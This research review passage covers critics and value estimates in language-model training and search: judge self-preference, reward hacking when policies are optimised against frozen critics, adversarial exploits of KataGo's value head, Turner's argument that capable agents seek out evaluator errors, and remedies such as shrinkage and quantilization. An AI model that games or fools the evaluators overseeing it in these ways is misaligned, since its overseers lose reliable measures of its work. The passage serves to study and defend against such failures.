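Another way to hold quality fixed is to show one answer to several judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models showed the effect, which ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

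The other judges' self-preference contributes to this gap. Each time a judge moves its own answer up one place, it pushes the other seven down by an average of a seventh of a place. If all eight judges do this equally, a measured gap of 1.22 means each moves its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it scores strictly in general. A test of self-preference therefore has to allow for how generous each judge is overall. How often a judge ranks its own answer above the others is also a poor measure of self-preference, since its answers may be better. Claude Opus 5 did so in 99.4% of comparisons, but the full panel also ranked its answers first overall.

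Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average gap slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the 200 questions tested. The judges therefore seem to respond to features of the text, such as style or formatting, rather than to the name. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' reviews, so we can't tell from their results whether a model or the rest of the panel was right when they disagreed.

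*UDA* (2025) compared models as judges on Arena Hard, a benchmark of answers to user prompts. Some rated their own answers higher than other judges did, and others rated them lower, with biases from −38% to +90%.

### From prompted judges to trained critics

None of these studies tested a value head. A prompted judge follows written instructions and may never have been trained on the outcomes of its verdicts. Training directly penalizes a critic for giving high scores to its policy's failures, which should remove most of any general bonus for the policy's own outputs. The critic may never have seen another policy's outputs, so it could score them too high or too low for reasons unrelated to self-preference.

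The effect sizes therefore don't carry over to value heads. Sareen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its own solutions was far more accurate at judging than a model that was only prompted to judge. The link between solving and judging is more likely to carry over, because a value head takes as input the same internal representation that the policy uses to solve the problem. The extent to which training on outcomes weakens that link is an open question.

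The policy and critic can share errors because they have layers and training data in common, because the critic gives higher scores to text to which the policy assigns high probability, or because training moves the policy towards outputs that the critic scores too highly.

### Common layers and common training data

If a solution with a sign error and a correct one produce the same internal representation in the policy's network, a value head has to give them the same score. The policy's next-token probabilities also depend on that representation, so they can't reflect the error either.

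Research on shared networks has mostly examined whether they train well. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) says that sharing a network lets the policy and critic use each other's features, but training one can interfere with the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy needs features for choosing actions, while the critic needs features for predicting returns. If the critic's loss dominates training, the shared layers may learn features that are good for predicting values but poor for improving the policy.

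Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the policy and critic each learn when they are separate networks. In video games with randomly generated levels, a separate critic's representation carried 35% more information than a shared one about which training level the agent was in, and a separate policy's carried 20% less. The critic's representations of consecutive states carried 48% less information about which action the agent had taken between them, and the policy's carried 23% more.

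A game level is roughly comparable to a prompt, and an action to a step in an attempt. If language models behave similarly, a separate critic would avoid some of the policy's blind spots but might learn more about the prompt and less about how attempts differ. That would make it worse at best-of-N. Garcin and colleagues argue that one representation generally can't be optimal for both the policy and the critic, and cite earlier reports that separate networks learn faster and generalize better. These measurements don't show whether the policy and the critic make the same errors.

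Separate networks can still share errors through the reward. If a maths checker looks only at the final answer, it gives full reward to flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. The policy learns to repeat that reasoning, and the critic learns to score it highly. Even models from different companies share some errors. On code tests that every model's program had failed, Pombal and colleagues found that judges from five companies wrongly passed the same failures more often than chance would predict. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

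The most direct evidence on language models suggests that sharing a network adds little error, since RL$^V$ verified solutions about as accurately as a separate verifier.

### A preference for familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues, whose work Ansari and colleagues describe, found that language-model judges rated predictable, low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. The policy assigns high probability to mistakes it makes often, so a bonus for familiar text raises their scores relative to correct answers it rarely writes. This bonus can change which candidate wins, unlike a fixed bonus for all of the policy's outputs.

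Familiarity doesn't explain all self-preference. Pombal and colleagues divided outputs into four groups by the judge's perplexity. Within the most familiar (lowest-perplexity) group, judges still marked failed code tests as passed 1.48 times as often when the code was their own, although the ratio was only 1.03 for medical answers. The less familiar groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to measure the effect reliably.

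They also asked nine judges whether each output was their own. On the coding task, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. Recognition may not cause this difference, because text in a model's usual style could be both easier to recognize and more likely to receive a high score. Whatever the cause, a judge that is more lenient towards some of its own outputs than towards others could pick the wrong one in best-of-N.

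A preference that all judges share, such as one for longer answers, can affect rankings as much as self-preference. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on average, slightly more than the average effect of self-preference. Candidates in a best-of-N batch differ in length, so this preference can change which one is chosen, regardless of who wrote them.

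### Training the policy to raise the critic's score

The critic's errors can also become the policy's errors. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers contain a mistake that makes the critic score them 0.5 too high, and all answers would otherwise have the same score. If training has the effect of an exponential tilt with $\beta = 4$, the share with the mistake rises to 28%, so the same critic now scores a much larger share of the policy's answers incorrectly.

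Lin and colleagues found signs of this problem in robot policies. Policies trained against a critic gained less when the same critic then chose among their candidates. The problem is weaker in PPO when a checker supplies the reward.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, observed a similar process in a language model system called RARO, which has no checker. One network acts as both the policy, which writes answers, and the critic, which compares a policy answer with an expert's and tries to identify the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer instead. Half of the critic's training examples come from a store of all past answers, to keep it from forgetting the policy's earlier tricks. Without that store, the critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 training steps, and the critic eventually called every comparison a tie. Cai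 and colleagues think the policy was cycling through patterns that fooled the critic for a while. Accuracy on their maths test was 35.4% without the store, compared with 41.3% for the full system.

### The case for a critic matched to its policy

Training on the policy's own outputs also helps the critic, because the policy's most common mistakes appear most often in the critic's training data. *Unlocking the Critic* trained its critic on 563,200 attempts. A mistake that occurred in 1 attempt in 200 would have appeared about 2,800 times, nearly always with a reward of zero if it usually led to a wrong answer. Another policy's attempts might have included it only a few times. Outcome training therefore tends to reduce correlated error, as long as the mistake lowers the reward and the network can represent it.

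The match also matters for unfinished text, which may partly explain why PPO-MCTS worked better with the policy's own critic than with a reward model.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It reached 41.3% accuracy when the policy and critic shared a network and 39.4% when they used separate networks. Cai and colleagues describe the drop as significant, but each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points from resampling the test questions. If those errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, larger than the 1.9-point gap. Resampling also leaves out variation between training runs. The result is weak evidence that sharing helps, and it gives no sign that sharing is harmful.

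RARO rewards its critic for identifying the expert's answer, which discourages the critic from preferring the policy's. A value head, by contrast, learns to predict returns, and its training doesn't require comparing the policy's answers with better ones from elsewhere.

RARO shows that a network can usefully choose among its own answers. Cai and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which the critic compared two of the policy's answers at a time, and a majority of four votes decided each match. With 16 answers per problem, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Any errors that the policy and critic shared did not cancel the benefit of selection.

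### An experiment to separate the two effects

To separate the benefit of training a critic on its own policy's outputs from the harm of errors the two share, researchers could train several policies from different base models on the same problems, each with its own critic. Every critic would score finished answers from every policy. The researchers would use a program to check the answers, then match them by problem, correctness and length. They should leave out unfinished text because its value depends on which policy will complete it.

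The average scores for matched answers, used in the expression defined earlier, would measure self-preference. The within-problem AUROC would show which critic best ranks each policy's attempts. That should be the policy's own critic if training on the policy's outputs matters most, or another policy's critic if errors shared by policy and critic matter more.

The two effects could also cancel, so each policy needs a second critic that starts from a different base model but learns from that policy's outcomes. This critic has the same training data as the policy's own critic but doesn't share layers with the policy. If it ranks the policy's attempts better than the policy's own critic does, and the same holds when the base models swap roles, then sharing layers makes the critic's rankings worse. Sareen and colleagues ran a small part of this design when they used RL$^V$'s verifier on the base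 model's answers, but they didn't compare it with a critic trained on the base model's own outcomes.

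## What happens when the value estimate is optimised hard

A critic's errors do more damage the harder a system optimizes the critic's score. Best-of-N only chooses among outputs that the policy writes. A search can assemble an output that the policy would almost never write in a single attempt, and training can turn a rare output into the policy's normal behaviour. A critic that works well in best-of-16 may therefore fail in a long search or a training run.

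Suppose the critic gives its top score to a worthless answer that takes five steps to write, each with a probability of 1 in 16. The policy then writes this answer about once in a million attempts, and best-of-64 returns it about 6 times in 100,000. If the critic also scores each of the five steps above the alternatives, a search that samples 64 options per step and keeps the best will produce the answer 92% of the time, using 320 samples. If we instead train the policy to imitate the winners of its own best-of-2 choices, and repeat this for 20 rounds, the worthless answer's share of the policy's outputs nearly doubles in each early round and ends at 63%, the same as best-of-N with a million candidates.

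### Training a policy on its critic's score

Li and colleagues, who measured how well a PPO critic ranks whole answers, also introduced reward-free policy optimization (RFPO). This method freezes the critic after an ordinary PPO run and continues to train the policy with the critic's score as the only reward.

The critic has a large length bias, meaning it tends to score longer answers lower. Correct answers scored 0.92 on average when shortest and 0.61 when longest, excluding those that hit the token limit. For wrong answers, the average fell from 0.37 to 0.17. Long answers were also more often wrong, so some of the link between length and score is legitimate. The rest lets a policy raise its reward by shortening its answers, without solving more problems.

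When Li and colleagues trained a policy on the raw score, its answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and they describe the policy as having stopped reasoning. The average score started 0.19 above the true success rate and rose to 0.70 above it. Accuracy on held-out competition problems had fallen 17 percentage points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic than the others, but a run with the main policy and critic and no length correction also went wrong, with answers becoming 35% shorter in 87 steps.

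In the next experiments, Li and colleagues estimated how scores change with length among answers with the same outcome, then subtracted varying amounts of that trend from the score as a length correction. The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, where the policy started at 21.2%. The strength of the correction is its typical spread among answers to one problem, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and incorrect answers.

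| Reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score, no correction | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Correction strength 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Correction strength 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Correction strength 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |
| True labels (ordinary PPO) | 25.0% | 21.7% | about 0 |

With the strongest correction, the policy peaked at 29.2%, above ordinary PPO's best result, and then fell below its starting point. Each peak is the highest of many noisy evaluations, so it is inflated (the optimizer's curse). Adjusting for this lowers the 29.2% to 25.7%, which is still higher than the adjusted peaks of 21.4% to 22.7% for the yes/no-reward runs described below. But the correction changed both answer length and accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from longer answers.

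The correction reversed the incentive instead of removing it. It lowered the scores of the shortest answers by about 0.11 and raised those of the longest by about 0.13. A single length curve also can't fit correct and wrong answers equally well. After a similar correction, longer correct answers still tended to score lower, while longer wrong answers now tended to score higher.

By step 250 of the run with the strongest correction, the average answer stated its conclusion 68 times, up from fewer than 2 at the start, and nearly all answers hit the token limit. Several measures that a developer might watch barely changed:

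- The critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on the training problems.
- The critic's overall AUROC on the policy's answers fell only from 0.968 to 0.932.
- Accuracy on a sample of training answers was 50%, compared with 43% at the start.

Accuracy on held-out problems did reveal the decline, and the number of restatements followed it closely, with a correlation of −0.87.

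### Why a yes/no reward held up better

The final version of RFPO gives a reward of 1 if the corrected score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[v(x,y) - b(\ell) > 0.5215\big],$$

where $v$ is the critic's score, $\ell$ is the answer's length and $b(\ell)$ is the length correction. With the raw score, a correct answer could earn about 0.3 more by being short. With a threshold, correct answers that score 0.61 and 0.92 both earn 1, and wrong answers that score 0.17 and 0.37 both earn 0. Changing the length no longer changes the reward.

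The incentive remains for answers close to the threshold, where a slightly higher score changes a 0 to a 1. This may be why a threshold without a length correction wasn't enough. In that run the threshold was 0.6, just below the average score of the longest correct answers, so many of those answers probably scored below it. Answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps, and accuracy gradually fell by 4 points.

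With both the threshold and the correction, the average answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps in three runs. After 300 steps, the policy from one of these runs averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO with true labels. The starting policy scored 40.0%, so PPO had gained only 1.8 points. Because there was so little improvement to reproduce, the comparison is weak evidence that a frozen critic can replace labels in general.

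The critic's overestimates also kept growing, though slowly. The share of answers that earned a reward was at most 1 percentage point above the true success rate at the start and about 5 points above it by step 300.

A frozen critic fails much sooner on outputs unlike those it learned from. When Li and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% finished, and from the first step the critic's average score was about 0.4 above the success rate. A policy trained on those scores solved 19.3% of the training problems within the limit, instead of 5.5%. But its accuracy on held-out problems, with room for full answers, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

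### Positions that Go programs misjudge

Go programs show what happens when a strong search relies on a faulty value estimate. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its value head, a critic trained on the outcomes of the policy's own games, predicts whether KataGo will win, and a tree search uses those predictions to choose moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges, in which KataGo's stones form a large ring that the opponent can capture. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

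More search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost most games. It lost all 1,000 games without search and 97.3% of games when it searched 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions per move, it lost 72% of 50 games. Search probably helps because some lines of play reach the capture, where the value head's estimate is correct. But the search mostly explores moves that the same network rates highly, so it can miss the danger for a long time.

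KataGo's search reduced the damage from its errors. The opponent learned to exploit them through training that used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019.

Value networks can also misjudge positions that no opponent has designed to fool them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a book problem with two rare capture patterns. The network's values were badly wrong for some of its positions, perhaps because such patterns are uncommon in the training data. The solver still found the solution, and its faster version examined 46,557 positions to do so.

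### Attempts to repair the Go networks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start a small share of its practice games. This worked against the original opponent, which lost all 50 games against a later network that used only light search. After further training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network with stronger search, still using the ring but in a slightly different way.

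Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others:

- **Practice from known positions.** A newly trained opponent won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 positions per move. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, this fell to 27% at 65,536. The developers added more practice positions, but yet another opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at the higher setting.
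- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended network beat the opponents from earlier rounds. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much compute as the network, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move.
- **A different kind of network.** A program built on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's usual network, had the same weakness.

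One new opponent got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, but most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer confirmed that these included the attack on the vision transformer and another that had looked different. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, whereas the networks learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea.

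Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would correct its value estimates. A language model's critic has a similar gap in its training if it learns only from its own policy's attempts, and hard optimization can push the policy toward outputs in that gap.

### Deeper search with a faulty evaluator

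Game theorists have known since the early 1980s that a deeper search can make decisions worse. They studied *minimax*, the classic method for two-player games, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move. Abramson (2013) reports in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* that in a large class of games, searching deeper with certain evaluators lowers the chance of finding a correct move.

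Suppose a player has 20 possible moves and all of them lose. An evaluator mistakes a lost position for a won one 5% of the time, independently for each position. If a program uses the evaluator to score the current position directly, it is wrong 5% of the time. If it looks one move ahead and takes the highest score, the optimizer's curse makes it wrong 64% of the time, because a single misjudged move is enough. Looking ahead reduces errors when many moves win, because the evaluator would have to misjudge every winning move to get the position wrong.

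*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a later analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found that deeper search is most likely to worsen play when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions often have very different true values, and the evaluator uses few distinct scores. The effect isn't widespread in real games, but it can occur in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. Researchers have also observed it in problems with a single decision-maker. *Research Re* (2024) likewise reports that deeper minimax search works poorly when a position's value is only weakly related to the values of the positions after it, but notes that several studies link deeper search to better play.

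Another factor is how early the evaluator can detect a win. When Abramson ran the same program with two evaluators, the search behaved pathologically with the one that detected wins only at the very end of the game, but not with the one that detected some wins earlier. Deeper search therefore helps when it reaches positions that the evaluator can evaluate more reliably, as KataGo's search does when it reaches the capture.

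A critic that guides text generation seems to meet only one of Nau's conditions, a large number of options at each step, because there are thousands of possible next tokens. Most of those tokens barely change the chance of success, and the critic's scores are continuous. The averaging in PPO-MCTS should also reduce the effect of a single overestimate. This comparison is rough because the conditions come mainly from two-player games.

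### Does an agent search for errors in its own ratings?

In a series of posts in 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more general argument about agents that choose plans by rating them. It has three premises:

1. The agent's aim is to find the plan that its evaluator rates highest.
2. The evaluator overrates some bad plans so much that they score above every good one.
3. The agent searches widely and skilfully enough to find one of those plans.

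If a bad plan gets the highest value estimate, the agent will carry it out. In Turner's example, we want an agent to make diamonds, but it looks for plans that an evaluator *predicts* will make diamonds. The best plan by that standard is one that tricks the evaluator into predicting an enormous number of diamonds. A simpler goal, such as planting flowers, wouldn't help, because a capable agent could trick the evaluator in the same way. Turner concludes that the design itself is at fault, since it works only if the evaluator can judge every plan the agent might think of.

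Turner distinguishes aiming for a high rating from merely using ratings. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the most appealing one isn't trying to obtain a high rating. Best-of-N with a few candidates is similar, because the policy generates them without aiming for a high rating from the critic. Turner also excludes systems that use ratings only during training, such as RFPO's policies, which answer questions without using the critic. So none of the experiments above tests the kind of agent Turner describes, but they do provide evidence on the other two premises.

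**Bad plans with the highest ratings.** Strong evaluators can overrate bad outputs. KataGo estimated a near-certain win in games it went on to lose, and training on a critic's raw score produced short, wrong answers with high scores. It is harder to show that some bad plan outscores *every* good one. Such a plan becomes more likely as the range of possible plans grows, and Turner expected little trouble when an agent has only a few simple actions to choose from. If ratings have a ceiling, good and bad plans may tie at the top, and the result depends on how many of the top-rated plans are good. RFPO's yes/no reward is designed to create such ties. The reward matched the answer checker on 93% of the answers used to set the threshold, so most of the answers that earned a reward were correct.

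In RFPO, training found the length bias within 100 steps without being directed towards it. But because training changes a policy gradually, it tends to find errors close to what the policy already does, which may not be the largest ones. The weakness in KataGo was much harder to find and required an opponent trained for that purpose. A search can also correct errors if it reaches real outcomes, as KataGo's does at the end of a game. An agent that only predicts the consequences of its plans has no such check, because its predictions may be wrong in the same places as its ratings.

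One reply to Turner is that an agent can reduce the optimisation pressure by limiting its search to a few plans, as in the example of the worthless answer. In RFPO's run with the strongest correction, stopping at the best checkpoint would have kept the gain, but identifying that checkpoint required held-out problems with known answers. Commenters also pointed out that a short list is only as safe as the process that produces it. If the policy has already trained against the evaluator, every plan on the list may exploit the same error.

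Another reply is that the evaluator could examine how the agent found a plan, including its reasoning, and not just the finished plan. Turner doubted this would be enough, and was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an agent as capable as itself. The RFPO results give the reply some support, because the average score looked normal, but anyone who read the answers would have noticed one that stated its conclusion 68 times. The Go results count against it, because each repair taught the network to recognize known tricks, and new opponents found variations that it missed.

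In Turner's alternative, a capable agent that cares about diamonds themselves could also foresee that some lines of thought would fool it, and avoid them because being fooled leads to fewer diamonds. Critics answered that training could instil the wrong goal, such as making *pictures* of diamonds, which the agent would then pursue just as hard. They also argued that a good evaluator could show the same foresight, for example by rejecting any plan that would make the agent much more capable without also improving the evaluator.

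Neither KataGo nor RFPO's policies can reason about where their value estimates fail, so their failures don't refute this reply. But KataGo was more than 99% confident in many of the positions it misjudged, which suggests that a model would need information besides the estimate itself to foresee where the estimate fails.

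## Ways to limit the damage from wrong estimates

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so correcting the winner's score doesn't necessarily change which candidate wins. Forecasting quality accurately may therefore require a different remedy from improving the outputs.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy for overestimated winners, which they describe in *The optimizer’s curse* as "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker first states how good the options are likely to be, then moves each estimate towards that expectation. The less accurate an estimate is, the further it moves. If the true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s_v$, and candidate $i$'s score $\hat v_i$ has an independent normal error with standard deviation $s_i$, the shrunk score is

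$$\tilde v_i = m + \frac{s_v^2}{s_v^2+s_i^2}\,(\hat v_i - m).$$

The table applies this to three robot movements, with $m = 0.5$ and $s_v = 0.2$.

| Movement | Raw score | Shrunk, all errors 0.2 | Shrunk, error 0.4 for the unusual movement and 0.1 for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Familiar, fast | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Familiar, slow | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

If the critic is equally accurate on all the movements, shrinkage lowers the winner's forecast from 0.90 to 0.70, but the unusual movement still wins. If the critic is much less accurate on the unusual movement, a familiar one wins instead. Equal shrinkage can still affect a comparison with an option outside the batch. If the robot could ask a person for help, and that option were worth 0.75, shrinking the scores would change the best choice from acting to asking.

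*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) develops a method that lets the amount of shrinkage differ between online experiments. Hu and Tang tested shrinkage in their instruction-rewriting loops, which have no critic. In one check with 16 questions, the average measured advantage of the winning rewrites differed from the true average by 5.0 points. Shrinkage reduced the gap to at most 0.6 points.

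Over 151 complete runs, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement, but the averages for individual settings were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points. The remaining error was common to all the rewrites in a batch, so comparing them with each other can't reveal it.

Hu and Tang could estimate the noise from the results on individual questions, but a critic normally gives only one score per answer, so an engineer needs real outcomes to set the amount of shrinkage. The simplest way is to run best-of-N on a few hundred problems with known answers and record how often winners with a given score are correct. If winners that score about 0.9 are correct 70% of the time, the forecast for those winners should be 0.7. This forecast applies only to the value of $N$ used in the test, because larger batches inflate the winner's score more.

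### Scoring the winner with a second critic

Double Q-learning chooses an action with one critic and scores it with another. In best-of-N, we can likewise use one critic to pick the winning output and another to estimate its quality. The outputs don't improve, because the choice is the same as before.

In the earlier example with normal errors, the winner of 16 candidates scored 2.50 on average, but its true value averaged only 1.25. A second critic with independent errors would score that winner 1.25 on average. If the two critics' errors had a correlation of 0.5, half the inflation would remain, and the second critic's score would average 1.88.

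Averaging the two critics' scores before selection would improve the choice. If their errors are independent, the winner's true value rises from 1.25 to 1.44. But both scores would then influence the choice, so neither would be an unbiased estimate of the winner's value.

Hu and Tang tested a related rule. The system chose a rewrite using half the questions and kept it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 questions, final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than under the ordinary rule (standard error 1.2). This is likely because eight questions are too few either to choose a rewrite or to check it.

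### Penalizing disagreement between critics

With several critics, we can subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the average score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \bar v(y) - \kappa\,\sigma(y),$$

where $\bar v$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' scores, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Here is an example with three critics and $\kappa = 1$:

| Answer | Critics' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized score |
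|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Wrong, in unusual notation | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Wrong, with a plausible formula | 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

With the penalty, the correct answer ranks above the one in unusual notation. The penalty doesn't help with the plausible formula, because all three critics make the same mistake about it.

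Critics trained on the same data can easily make the same error, because they learn from the same rewards and often start from the same pretrained model, as a policy and its critic do. Comparing critics trained with different random seeds mainly reveals errors that depend on the seed.

Errors that critics share also limit how much averaging helps. If half of the error variance is common to all the critics, averaging four of them reduces the variance by 37.5%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 50%. Critics trained on different data or from different base models would probably share less error, but each one adds to the compute needed for scoring.

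The evidence from robot critics is about training, not about choosing among outputs, and in offline training even the lowest of twenty critics' estimates was far too high. For external reward models, Khalaf and colleagues describe ensembling as one of several remedies that have had varying success. Like conservative training, a disagreement penalty can also rule out a correct but unusual answer.

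### Selecting less strongly

We can also rely less on the scores without changing them. The table compares several selection rules on the earlier example of a model attempting a problem. In that example, 20% of attempts are correct and score 0.8, 1 in 200 contains a flaw that gives it a score of 0.9, and the other wrong attempts score 0.1.

| Selection rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Highest score of 512 | 8% |
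| Highest score of 17 | 90% |
| Sample from 512 in proportion to $e^{50 \times \text{score}}$ | 30% |
| Sample from 512 in proportion to $e^{10 \times \text{score}}$ | 93% |
| Random choice from the top 10% of 512 | 95% |

All of these rules can work well here, but each has a setting that someone has to choose. With exponential sampling, the right setting depends on the scale of the scores. If a critic's scores were ten times as large, the multiplier would have to be a tenth as large.

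Khalaf and colleagues choose the setting with a method called HedgeTune, which needs a set of answers with both scores and true rewards. For best-of-N, it has two steps:

1. Replace each score with the answer's position $u$ in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
2. Find the $N$ at which the average true reward $r(u)$ of the winner stops rising, by solving
$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

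In the example, $r(u)$ is 1 between 0.795 and 0.995 and 0 elsewhere, and the solution is $N = 17$. Quality can switch between rising and falling more than once as $N$ grows, so it is safer to calculate the average reward over the whole range of $N$ than to accept the first solution.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method with external reward models. In a synthetic test, they made the scores misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to one prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, exponential sampling with the best multiplier gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. When more candidates eventually lowered the true reward, tuning $N$ or the multiplier avoided the decline. Lin and colleagues had already tuned $N$ with critics trained on the robot data their policy imitated,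 but they chose $N$ using the same results they reported.

Large values of $N$ are hard to tune because the estimated accuracy of best-of-$N$ then depends mostly on the few answers with the highest value estimates. With 500 labelled answers to one prompt, the standard error of that accuracy is up to about 3 percentage points for best-of-4 and up to about 13 for best-of-64.

The best setting also varies between prompts. If the model solved the problem in only 2% of attempts, with the same rate of flawed answers, best-of-17 would be right 27% of the time, while the best choice, $N = 80$, would be right 54% of the time. A random choice from the top 10% would be right only 20% of the time, because most of that group would be ordinary wrong answers. A random choice from the top 2.5% would be right 80% of the time on both problems.

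### Quantilizers

Quantilization means drawing at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of a policy's outputs. No output can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the policy, however high its score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizers as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximize expected utility.

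Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's main guarantee. Suppose the scores never underrate an output and overrate the policy's ordinary outputs by $k$ on average. Then

$$\text{average true value} \;\ge\; \text{average score} - \frac{k}{q}.$$

If correct and flawed answers both scored 1 in the example, with flawed answers just ahead, and all other answers scored 0, then $k$ would be 0.005. With $q = 0.1$, the rule is guaranteed an accuracy of at least $1 - 0.05 = 95\%$, which is exactly what it achieves. Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee if this average is all we know about the errors.

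The guarantee doesn't cover scores that can also be too low. Carey shows that if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only the original policy has a guarantee. If the score can be too low by any amount but too high only by a limited amount, either choosing the highest-scoring output or sampling from the original policy gives the best guarantee, and quantilization does worse than the better of the two.

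Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of for moving. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat reinforcement learning trained on the misleading reward in all three tasks. But quantilization did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations only for the hopping robot, and only when it used the top 1%. It did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

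These experiments used hand-written rewards instead of critics. The closest test with a policy's own critic is in SfBC, which averages the four highest-scoring robot movements.

### How coverage limits selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how close selection can come to a better policy, $\pi^*$, when the scores are imperfect. Their results depend on two quantities. One is $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared error of the scores on the policy's ordinary outputs. The other is a coverage coefficient, which compares how often $\pi^*$ and the actual policy $\pi$ produce the same outputs:

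$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

Suppose $\pi^*$ gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as $\pi$ does. If $\pi$ is right 20% of the time, $C$ is 5, and if it is right 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. A lower $C$ means good outputs are easier to find.

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the average reward of best-of-N falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most about

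$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows, because the batch is more likely to contain a good output. The second rises because best-of-N can make an output up to $N$ times as likely as before, so the average squared error on selected outputs can reach $N\varepsilon^2$. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at this rate.

With the best $N$, the bound is roughly $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, while the lowest loss that any method can guarantee is roughly $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For $C = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are about 0.08 and 0.02. If $\pi^*$ makes no output much more likely than $\pi$ does, the gap largely disappears and a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, since in the example above every correct answer becomes exactly five times as likely.

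For other cases, Huang and colleagues propose *inference-time pessimism*. It gives each output a weight

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\text{score}(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the caution and $\lambda$ makes the policy's average weight equal to 1. The method estimates $\lambda$ from a batch of samples. It then goes through the samples one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

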